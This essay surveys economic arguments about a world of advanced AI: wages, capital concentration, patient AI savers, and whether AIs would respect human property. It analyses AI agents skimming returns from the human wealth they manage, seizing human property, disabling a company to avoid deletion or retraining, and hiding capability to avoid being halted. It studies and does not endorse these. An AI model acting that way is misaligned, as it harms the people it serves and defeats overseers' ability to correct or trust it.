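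People can be paid for work that robots can't do, whether the customer is a human or an AI. An AI that needs a cable laid, for example, will pay a person to lay it if no robot can. Korinek's third exception, for human labour that AIs cannot do without, is the extreme case. But once a robot can do the job, the person's pay falls as robot time gets cheaper.

### AIs as employers

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the fullest case that AIs with their own goals would keep hiring people. Their larger argument is that AIs which can own property and make contracts would rather trade with people than fight them. This requires people to have labour to sell, because trade in land and materials ends once the AIs have bought what they want.

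They expect people to remain better at some tasks for longer than many assume, because training data may be scarce in some fields, robots sense less than a human hand does, and AI still fails at surprising things. Once AI is better at those tasks too, their argument rests on comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could maintain its own servers, but steering a repair robot would take computing time away from finding primes. So it hires a person and offers in return something it can produce with little computing time, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

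Human work would still pay a living only if AI is limited by a resource that people don't use up by working, and that resource stays valuable to the AI. Chips qualify, but energy doesn't, because people also use energy when they work. Suppose an AI draws one kilowatt and works a hundred times as fast as a person. It can do a person's eight-hour day of work with 0.08 kilowatt-hours. The person's food for that day contains a little over two kilowatt-hours, and growing it took more. An AI short of energy would use about 97% less of it by doing the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that such an AI would have reason to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

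Horses failed the same test. By Smith's account, they were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, and their feed was getting cheaper, but they took up city land and people's time that had become more valuable for other uses.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people could become immensely wealthy because AIs would pay well to keep valuable chips running. But the value of the chips doesn't imply high pay. An employer will pay no more than the cheapest alternative costs, which here is a hundredth of an hour of AI time. If an hour of AI time were worth $10,000, the ceiling on the technician's pay would be $100. At $2 an hour, the ceiling is two cents, however much the AI values primes. The vaccine example is stronger, because the AI would lose nothing by sharing a formula it already has, and the formula could be worth a great deal to people. But a formula doesn't provide food, and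 the AI can pay each person with it only once.

### Ants and slow partners

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because people can't communicate with ants, not because ants have nothing to offer. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if it were sugar. For perhaps $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and they could also clean pipes or look for leaks inside walls. But people can't explain the job to an ant or agree on payment, and an ant probably couldn't remember a promise for five minutes. AIs will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle won't apply.

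Grace's reply shows that the analogy fails, but it offers little reassurance about human wages. Ants would be worth hiring because they can go where people can't, and Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Grace adds that even a creature without skills can be worth paying to get out of the way. That would be payment for giving up space, though, and people can charge for space only if others respect their claim to it.

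Communication also takes time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal of Smith, objects that the simplifying assumptions in economic models may fail in an economy full of AI. The textbook example of comparative advantage leaves out the time and effort of dealing with the other party. If an hour of human work saves an AI a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, but the AI needs 40 seconds to explain the job and check the result, it is better off doing the job itself, even if the person works for nothing.

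Waiting for a person to finish a task can cost an AI more than explaining the task. Suppose a server that earns $100 an hour breaks down. An AI fixes it in 36 seconds, which costs $1 in lost server time and $1 in AI time. A person takes an hour, which costs $100 in lost server time, so the AI would be the better choice even if the person worked for free. Work that can be planned ahead, such as routine cleaning, avoids this problem, and one long set of instructions could cover months of it. AIs might therefore keep hiring people for those jobs, but not for jobs where a machine has to wait for a person.

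### A model in which trade stops

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach the harsher conclusion that much stronger agents may not benefit weaker ones at all. In their model, each agent divides its money in fixed proportions between its own products and those of others. A given buyer always gets the same satisfaction, or utility, from each dollar spent on a given seller. The total amount of money never changes, and each agent wants the highest average utility in the very long run.

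With two agents, A spends a fraction p of its money on B, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A. In the long run A holds the share q/(p + q) of all the money. If A gets a units of utility per dollar from its own products and b from B's, its long-run utility is

V = q[pb + (1−p)a] / (p + q).

Spending on B gives A more per dollar if b is larger than a, but it also sends money to B. As a result, A buys from B only if b is at least twice a. Suppose a is 1, b is 1.5, and both agents spend everything on each other. Each then holds half the money, and A's utility is 0.75. If A stops buying while B continues, A ends up with all the money and a utility of 1. So A stops, B does the same if its position is similar, and trade ends. If they started with equal amounts of money, A's utility is then only 0.5, less than when they traded. Not trading is always an equilibrium, because anyone who buys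 from a partner who never buys back runs out of money.

Cai and colleagues then take two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI never buys from a human, since it would get more per dollar from its own products and keep the money. If a human bought from an AI, the money would never return to either human. In every equilibrium, therefore, the two groups don't trade with each other, and the AIs contribute nothing to the humans.

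The proof works because the model holds prices fixed, which leaves out the adjustment that comparative advantage depends on. Suppose an AI gets 100 units of utility per dollar from its own work, and one unit per dollar from a person who charges $10 an hour. If the person charges five cents an hour instead, the AI gets 200 units per dollar, which is enough to satisfy even the doubling rule. In a real market, people short of money would cut their prices until AIs bought from them or the wage was too low to live on.

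The model also has an infinite time horizon, so only the distant future counts, whereas a real sick person would gladly buy a cure from an AI today and be poorer afterwards. Cai and colleagues plan to add discounting and a growing money supply. The model's constant utility per dollar is unrealistic too, because it means that an agent never tires of its own products. The result is therefore weak evidence that trade would stop, but it does show that people can't go on buying from AIs unless AIs also buy something from them.

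### Customers who want a person

Some customers would rather have a human singer, nurse or priest than an AI. A commenter on *Wages under superintelligence* points out that people pay extra for paintings by elephants and once bought pet rocks, and doubts that this side of human nature will go away. Smith imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut and $2,000 to see a doctor.

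Restrepo treats the human touch as something that enough computation can make up for, and suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked warmth. A preference for people raises the wage ceiling by making h large. If a patient would give up an hour with a human therapist only for 50 hours of an AI therapist's effort, and AI time costs $2 an hour, the human can charge up to $100. But as Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out, AIs may not want human therapists. For an AI customer, h might be a hundredth, and the most it would pay for the hour is then two cents.

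Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer that people do certain things. This is conceivable, since Wang and colleagues found that models prefer some tasks to others, though nobody seems to have intended this. But those preferences were about tasks the models did themselves. There is no comparable evidence that a model would pay more for something because a person made it.

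Salib and Goldstein also mention the Baumol effect, in which sectors that are slow to automate take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. This is how farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy. But the effect depends on buyers still wanting what the slow sectors produce. If AIs do most of the spending, human services could shrink as a share of the economy even while their price rises.

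That leaves human customers, who need money of their own. Let R be people's income from property, X what AIs spend on human work, and θ the fraction of their income that people spend on each other's work. Total wages are then

W = θ(W + R) + X, so W = (θR + X)/(1 − θ).

If people have $100 of property income, spend a quarter of all their income on human work and sell nothing to AIs, their wages come to $33. If they spend half, wages rise to $100. But if they have no property income and sell nothing to AIs, wages are zero however much people value each other's work, because the rest of their spending goes to machines and doesn't return to them as income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become much better off anyway, partly because they also earn income from investments.

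## Whether people could live on what they own

That forecast by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil depends on people having investments. If wages disappeared in an economy full of machines, the owners of the machines and the land under them would still receive income. Suppose the law protects property and investments return 10% a year after inflation. Someone with $1 million could spend $50,000 a year without working, reinvest the rest of the return, and still get richer every year.

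In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) describe an economy of this kind. They revive the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so wealth becomes increasingly concentrated until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers and accumulating it lowered returns and raised wages. But once robots could do the work, they argue, owners could keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns, and their share of all income would rise towards 100%.

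### Who owns the capital now

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the public shares that American households own, while the poorer half hold 1%. If dividends averaged $10,000 a person, people in the poorer half would average $200 each, and people in the richest 1% would average $540,000.

For the poorer half, about half of what wealth they have is real estate, usually a home. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely badly placed to gain from automation. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, and a robot factory needs neither. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. (A house does spare its owner from paying rent, which would be worth a lot if housing became expensive.)

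The fastest-growing firms may also be closed to small investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. A person whose pension tracks the stock market owns little of a start-up until it sells shares to the public, and by then much of its growth may be over.

Gaps between rich and poor countries could become harder to close in the same way. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment for underused workers to operate. If robots do the work, a country's income depends mainly on how much capital it starts with. Natural resources would help some countries, but these resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

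### Starting with nothing

Today someone with no wealth can save part of a wage. Most wealth also passes between generations this way. Young workers buy assets, live on them in retirement, and leave behind an economy with more equipment and therefore higher wages. Without wages, the young would have nothing to save. Trammell and Patel point out that a family that spent its fortune could then essentially never recover it.

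People without property could still sell haircuts or therapy to people with property, as in the wage formula at the end of the previous section. Otherwise they would depend on gifts. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that those who own no capital would die unless they received charity from governments or private donors. Supporting them would take a small share of income if output had grown a lot. Suppose a quarter of people own nothing and average income has risen from $50,000 to $500,000. Giving each of them $50,000 a year would then take 2.5% of all income, though owners might not agree to pay it.

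The technology writer Ben Thompson is less worried. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. I think this would be roughly right for anything robots can make from abundant materials.

The argument is incomplete for food and housing, because a machine that could feed everyone would still need land and energy, and somebody would have to pay for them.

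How much people save also matters more when returns are high. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay about wealth after superintelligence, gives an extreme case in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next $50,000.

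### Why wealth drifts to the patient

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out what happens when families that last for ever differ in their discount rates. A family with a discount rate of 5% values a pleasure 5% less for each year it has to wait. If the interest rate is above its discount rate, the family saves and its spending rises over time. If the interest rate is lower, the family runs down its capital, then borrows, and its spending falls towards bare subsistence. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and the improvident barely surviving.

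Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, later confirmed the conjecture in a formal model. Capital accumulates and the interest rate falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household, which ends up owning all the capital. The other households live on their wages. Hayashi (2020) notes that this happens regardless of who earned more or started out richer.

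Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about preferences, a household that lives on its investments spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. Its wealth therefore grows at the interest rate minus the discount rate. If a person's discount rate is 5% and an AI's is 1%, both get richer at an interest rate of 10%. At 3%, the AI's wealth grows by 2% a year and the person's shrinks by 2%. At 1%, the AI's wealth stays constant and the person's halves about every 17 years.

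The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that owners' share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. Savers want a return of perhaps 3–5% a year for putting off spending. Once land shortages or rapid obsolescence push the return on new capital down to that level, savers stop adding capital, so the return stops falling and labour keeps some share of income. Labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if returns stayed above that level for ever, however much capital there was.

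This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's endpoint, but it assumes that all savers want about the same return. AIs content with a 1% return would keep building capital after people had stopped, pushing the return below what people need to hold on to theirs. The diminishing returns that protect workers in Albrecht's model would therefore ruin impatient owners in an economy with patient AIs.

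Obsolescence also reduces how much owners can live on. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors lose 30% of their value a year. Someone with $100,000 of chips that bring in $40,000 a year would have to reinvest $30,000 to maintain the value of their holdings, leaving $10,000 to live on.

Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find an exception to Becker's result in which less patient households can sometimes hold capital permanently if new people without wealth keep joining the economy. This is probably because capital has to be spread over more and more people, which keeps the interest rate up. But those newcomers can start building wealth by saving from their wages.

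None of these results shows that AIs would be more patient than people. An AI doesn't age, and Trammell and Patel suggest that it may be easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one. But an AI that expects its owner to replace it next year has little reason to save. Buchanan and Foster's tests measured how language models trade return against risk, which doesn't tell us how long they would wait for a return. Still, AIs wouldn't need to be patient on average for these results to apply, because the few that save most would end up with most of the AI-owned wealth.

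Among people too, those who spend the smallest share of their wealth end up owning most of it. Suppose that AIs own 1% of all wealth and spend 1% of what they own each year, that people who spend equally little own 10%, and that everyone else spends more. In the long run, humanity keeps about 91% of all wealth, but nearly all of that belongs to the small group of patient people. Trammell and Patel expect people like these, or their trusts and foundations, to end up owning most wealth, but add that the winners must also take the right amount of risk. Suppose a repeated bet either triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. Someone who stakes everything each time has the highest average winnings, but a 99.9% chance of being broke after ten rounds. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 6% a round.

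### AIs that start with 1% of all wealth

Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending charities to gain a growing share of wealth, but they don't consider AIs as owners. *Dos Capital* calls this omission odd and argues that if the law lets AIs own capital, they will end up with all of it, though that could take a long time.

Suppose everyone earns 10% a year. People spend 5% of their wealth each year and AIs spend 1%, so human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 9%. If AIs start with 1% of the total, then after t years, with continuous compounding, the ratio of AI wealth A to human wealth H is

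A/H = e^(0.04t) / 99.

They draw level when t = ln 99 / 0.04, or after about 115 years.

| Year | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 12 | 93% |
| 100 | 150 | 64% |
| 115 | 310 | 50% |
| 150 | 1,800 | 20% |
| 200 | 22,000 | 3% |

For the first 50 years hardly anything seems to happen. By year 115 people are 310 times richer and own half of everything.

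If AIs and people earn the same return, the rate doesn't affect when AIs' wealth catches up with people's, which depends only on the four-point gap in spending. At a return of 4%, AIs still catch up in year 115, but by then human wealth has fallen by more than two thirds because people spend more than they earn. If AIs could earn two percentage points more than people, perhaps by investing in private firms earlier, they would catch up after 77 years.

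People could keep their 99% by spending 1% of their wealth a year too, but this is a lot to ask. Someone with $1 million would have to live on $10,000 a year instead of $50,000, and their spending would take 40 years to overtake that of a neighbour who carried on as before.

### When a smaller share becomes a smaller amount

For most goods, a falling share is harmless. If robots can make 310 times as many shirts, people can buy 310 times as many, regardless of what AIs buy. *Dos Capital* describes having a thousand times today's wealth as a welcome outcome, even in a world where others own galaxies. Thompson thinks worries about inequality in such a world come mostly from people comparing themselves with others.

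Land is different because nobody can make more of it, and energy would be too if its supply were capped. Suppose land and energy receive a constant share of all income. Their price then rises in step with total wealth, which has grown about 620-fold by year 115. Human wealth has grown only 310-fold, so it buys half as much land as it did at the start. More generally, the amount of land that human wealth can buy shrinks each year at the rate

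(1 − h)(c_h − c_m),

where h is the human share of wealth and c_h and c_m are the fractions of their wealth that people and machines spend. In the example this is 0.04% a year at first, 2% when the two sides are level, and nearly 4% in the end. The rate of return isn't in the formula, so faster growth can't slow the loss.

Take a household that starts with $1 million and spends $50,000 a year, including $5,000 for the land and energy behind its food, heating and housing. In year 170 it spends almost $250 million a year, enough to buy thousands of times as many shirts as at the start, but the same land and energy now cost almost $250 million too. From then on it can't afford them even if it buys nothing else, and it will soon go hungry.

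That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Cutting the land and energy a household needs by 90%, through better farming and building, would delay it to about year 230. But Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to natural resources, now about 5%, to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. If that share had risen to just 25% by about year 115, the household would run into trouble then.

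The household could protect itself by owning the land it needs and never selling. Likewise, in Korinek's model, people who kept their land did well however good machines became. The people in this example lose land only because they spend 5% of their wealth a year, which eventually means selling land. If they sold their shares first, and land made up 5% of all wealth, they could own every acre until about year 188, when they would have nothing else left to sell. A household that spent only its rent could keep its land indefinitely, although it would have to turn down higher and higher offers.

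### Owners who can't follow their managers

We have assumed so far that owners receive everything their capital earns. But few people could run an automated chip factory or judge whether someone else was running it well, so AIs would probably manage most human wealth. Some of them might keep part of the return for their own purposes. This would be an agency rent, like the $300 that a firm's AI diverted in the earlier example, but much larger.

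Suppose AI managers keep a fixed share of the 10% return on human wealth, invest it, and, as before, spend 1% of their holdings a year.

| Return kept by AI managers | AIs draw level after | Human wealth by then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 115 years | 310 |
| 1 point | 35 years | 4.0 |
| 2 points | 23 years | 2.0 |
| 4 points | 13 years | 1.1 |

Agency rents matter far more here than the AIs' initial 1%. If managers keep four percentage points, AIs that start with nothing catch up with people only about three months later than AIs that start with 1%. People still hold title to every asset they began with, and their accounts still show growth. If the managers took more than five percentage points, human wealth would start to shrink.

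Competition could prevent much of this. Investors who can compare managers move their money to the ones that keep the least, which is how index funds became so cheap. But if every manager keeps two percentage points of a 10% return, 8% looks normal and nobody complains. Owners need at least one honest manager, or some other way to know what their capital could have earned. An AI that wanted exactly what its owner wanted would solve the problem, since it could check the other managers and would understand the business as well as they do. So whether ownership protects people depends heavily on whether developers can build such AIs.

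### Will capital matter more, or change hands?

The blogger L Rudolf L has argued that capital will matter more once AI replaces labour. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Outstanding people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. If an AI were an outstanding researcher, anyone with enough chips could copy it, so money would buy results more easily, and people without money would lose their main way of getting ahead.

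*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to this argument, which it summarizes as predicting a frozen distribution of wealth because equally good AI advisers would get everyone the same return. As the 115-year example shows, equal returns would keep the distribution fixed only if people also spent at equal rates. The essay adds that voters might tax fortunes, that large families divide them, and that people alive early enough to compound their savings for a thousand years could be vastly richer than anyone born later. If Rudolf is right, though, ownership is worth more than ever, and people start out owning nearly everything.

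Others doubt that people would keep what they own. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge's main example is the European aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but within one or two centuries they were a minor force, even in countries that had no political revolution. The new wealth was in factories and railways, which they didn't know how to value. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so industrialists kept much of the gain.

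Millidge argues that the owners' share must keep falling if even 1% of new value leaks to newcomers. This is true but misleading, because how fast the share falls depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a fraction of the new wealth that would have gone to people goes to AIs instead. With a leak of 1%, people still own 95% of everything after ten doublings, when the economy is about 1,000 times larger. With a leak of 50%, closer to what Millidge thinks is realistic, they own 5.6%. Even then they are 58 times richer than before, just as many aristocrats' descendants are better off than their ancestors were. But if the price of land has risen with the economy, their wealth buys only 5.6% as much land as before.

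The comparison with aristocrats is weaker if copying drives an AI's pay down to its running cost. Industrialists and workers took over because they could keep what they earned and save some of it, but an AI paid only its running cost has nothing to save. People who begin with all the wealth would then lose very little of it except through agency rents. AIs would have to save early, while they are still scarce. An AI that earns $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run could save $40,000, if the law let it keep the money. Growing at 9% a year, one year's savings would be worth about $1.25 billion after 115 years. If a person held the same $40,000 and spent 5% of the balance each year, it would grow to about $12.6 million over the same period.

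## Whether AI agents would respect human property

Every calculation so far about people living off land or shares assumes that nobody takes those assets from them. This is reasonable while people run the courts and the police. But if AIs come to own most of the wealth and do most of the work, including that of judges and police officers, people will keep their property only if AIs have some reason to leave it alone.

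Hanson suggested in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should judge very capable machines the way they would judge a country to retire to. A retiree has little to offer an employer and a lot to lose to thieves, so they need the locals to obey the law but not to share their tastes. If the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, it matters much less what they want.

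In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to leave human property alone because they will need secure property to deal with each other. Property is secure only while everyone expects others to respect it. Taking everything from people would weaken that expectation, which would also harm the AIs that own property. The argument applies even if AIs don't like people or want their labour, in which case people could live entirely on rent and dividends.

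Assadi supports the first premise by pointing out that property doesn't seem to rest on instinct. Hunter-gatherers force good hunters to share their kills, at first by ridicule and sometimes by murder. Large societies adopted property because it solves coordination problems, and AIs would have those problems too.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly historical. All the property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear being next. When the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and farm produce after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories.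 People who live on dividends produce nothing, so robbing them would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that do the work.

### How much fear it takes

Suppose that people own a share s of all wealth. If AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own, they gain s. Suppose also that the seizure creates a probability q that an AI later loses its original property, which costs the AIs q(1−s) on average. Restraint pays when

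q > s/(1−s).

The table applies this to the earlier example in which people spend 5% of their wealth each year and AIs spend 1%.

| Year | Human share of wealth | Risk of later loss that makes restraint pay |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 50% | 100% |
| 150 | 20% | 25% |
| 170 | 10% | 11% |
| 200 | 3% | 3% |
| 230 | 1% | 1% |

Before year 115, people own more than AIs do, and no risk of later loss could outweigh what AIs would gain by seizing human property. AIs would then hold back only if they expected to lose a fight or to wreck the property in the process. After year 115, AIs have less to gain, but people are less able to defend themselves. Damage to the economy would also reduce the gain. If people own 1% of all wealth and the seizure makes investors nervous enough to lower the value of the AIs' own wealth by 1%, the AIs gain nothing.

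An AI that seizes human property might lose its own only decades later, but the delay matters less to a patient AI. An AI that spends 1% of its wealth a year still has 61% of it, in present value, unspent after 50 years. If people own 1% of all wealth, a 1.7% risk of losing what it has left at that date is enough to deter it from seizing human property. It would take a 12% risk to deter an AI that spends 5% a year. This is mildly reassuring, since the patient AIs would end up with most of the AI-owned wealth.

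However, the condition assumes that AIs share what they take. Suppose 1,000 equally wealthy AIs together own 99% of everything and one of them can take the remaining 1% for itself. Its wealth would grow about elevenfold, so even the certainty of losing its original property later wouldn't deter it, and the other AIs would have to stop it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) expects AI agents to respect human property, because a rogue AI's attempt to take over would threaten every other owner, human or digital. These owners would share an interest in stopping it, but each would prefer that the others do the fighting. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, host Daniel Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking something, and that once one does, the others see less reason to hold back. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one takes something is 39% with 100 AIs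 and 92% with 500. Filan's guest, Assadi, found this possibility somewhat concerning but said that AIs might police each other.

### Could an AI be next?

The size of q depends on whether an AI can imagine itself in people's position. Filan doubted that it can, because a working AI has much less in common with a person who lives on dividends than someone from Ohio has with an Alaskan. AIs could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful, without fearing for their own.

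Assadi replied in the AXRP interview that today's useful AIs will later become obsolete. An AI that has saved for years and then loses its work to a newer model would be in the position people are in now, and it would regret having helped set the precedent of taking property from the obsolete. Even AIs that expect never to become obsolete may employ weaker ones, which could then refuse to keep working for the same pay. Filan objected that the strong AIs could seize the weak ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. But the weak AIs could wreck the computers first, and if small, cheap models are always best for repetitive work, the strong AIs would have to build new small models anyway.

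This answer works fairly well against a rule that takes property from anyone who is useless, but less well against a rule that only AIs may own property, because no AI will ever become human. Assadi considers that rule too, and notes that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and that groups containing both humans and AIs are as natural as an alliance of AIs against people. But if people denied AIs all rights, they would be creating the division between humans and AIs themselves. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

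Denying property rights to one group sometimes disrupts trade more widely, but not always. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of rich merchants it accused of being secret Jews. Foreign traders couldn't collect debts from a merchant in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. But in the American South, the law prevented enslaved people from owning anything for about two centuries, while slaveholders bought, sold and borrowed against their property quite securely. Evidently, a rule can exclude a whole class from ownership for generations without making owners fear for their own property, if everybody can see who belongs to that class.

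### AIs that coordinate better than people

Assadi concedes that property would be pointless among AIs that could coordinate perfectly, since its purpose is to solve coordination problems. But even fully rational parties can fail to agree. They may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that they will keep a promise later. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI can prove little by showing its code. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in the enforcer.

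AI agents might not need to coordinate perfectly to take human property, though, if they were far better at coordinating than people. Assadi answers with the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach, who understands almost nothing about how Amazon organises its business but is still safe from it. The comparison leaves out that Amazon doesn't run the courts and that the ice-cream seller has a vote.

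As a counterexample, Filan noted that people kill pigs, which plainly don't want to die, without worrying that this sets a bad example for AIs. In the AXRP interview, Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about living under stronger minds, whereas AIs will know that successors are coming. The second reply is rather weak, because most people who work on AI risk have thought about it and, as far as Filan knows, still eat meat.

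### One AI far ahead of the rest

None of this would restrain an AI that has no equals, because nobody would be left to draw lessons from what it did. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in software ability, the most likely way for such an AI to appear, at 5–10%. The estimate starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which progress keeps accelerating if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assadi thinks past data make that about as likely as not, but lowers the probability because AIs improving themselves that fast would have a fixed stock of chips and would need to produce all their own data.

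Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect power to become concentrated even without a sudden takeoff. The AI with the best software can copy it onto all the hardware it controls, whereas a human ruler cannot copy a good brain. Small differences between AIs would then compound, and one AI might come to dominate the others. If they are right, AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next might protect people for only a limited time.

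In the AXRP interview, Assadi estimates the overall risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10% if AIs receive property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### What conquerors took

AI safety researchers sometimes point to colonial conquests as a warning, but Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. According to a Mongol chronicle, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

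In each of these cases, the conquered people were useful. Indian princes and Aztec nobles made it cheaper to govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. This supports the view that conquerors spare people who are still useful to them. People with nothing to offer except a claim to land are in a position closer to that of the Cherokees. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to teach the Cherokees modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and would give up the rest, partly under pressure. Andrew Jackson's government later drove them out. Assadi calls the removal irrational even for the Americans, because it taught other tribes not to trust treaties and made later wars more expensive. That may be true, but settlers went on trading the land under secure titles. Even under the policy that Assadi considers rational, the Cherokees would have lost most of their land.

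In Tasmania, Europeans took everything, killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal settlement. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the absence of any authority to negotiate with, though part of this history is disputed. Assadi concludes that expropriation is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a weak one, and that AIs that develop gradually under human law would behave differently.

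### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that peace between humans and AIs would come from trade rather than from fear of setting a precedent. They start from current law, which treats AIs as property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to prevent this by disabling the company and anyone who would help the company. Each side can either attack the other or leave it alone.

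| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because after one side broke it, there might be no court left where the other could sue.

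Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. In Salib and Goldstein's version of that right, people still exploit AIs but leave them better off, so people get 3,500 and AIs get 1,500. An AI then prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get from mutual conflict. But if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving up the 1,000 needed to keep AIs obedient would have left people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone.

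Contracts change the game because they let the two sides trade repeatedly. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 either could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount rate of about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but only 0.7% if they trade monthly.

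The series of trades must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would attack instead of making it. Since both could foresee this, each would attack instead of making the second-to-last trade, and so on back to the first. AIs that expected human work to become worthless in a particular year would be in roughly this position.

Even with endless trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Trading is the better choice if the probability of being attacked is below (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000), where V is the value of long-run trade. This threshold is 83% if V is 10,000, but only 9% if V is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights could help build trust by signalling that people intend to trade.

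But such signals can mislead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which people would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. If letting it continue would bring people a gain of 1 when it shares their goals and a loss of 10 when it doesn't, they would halt it even if they were 90% sure it shared their goals. A capable AI, friendly or not, therefore has a motive to look weak, and people can't easily tell when it has become strong enough to do without them.

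There is fairly good evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These people all had something to offer each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI that could win while losing almost nothing, and for the energy-starved AI described earlier. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar limit in a game between one AI and human authorities. Once the AI expects to do at least as well from confrontation as from peace, the authorities have reason to strike first, and conflict is the only equilibrium.

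### Peace on bad terms

People could avoid a war with AIs and still lose much of their property. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. But if the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from a war and people would expect 4%. Both would then accept any settlement that left people with between 4% and 24%. If people owned half of everything on paper, they would have to give up more than half of their property to keep the peace.

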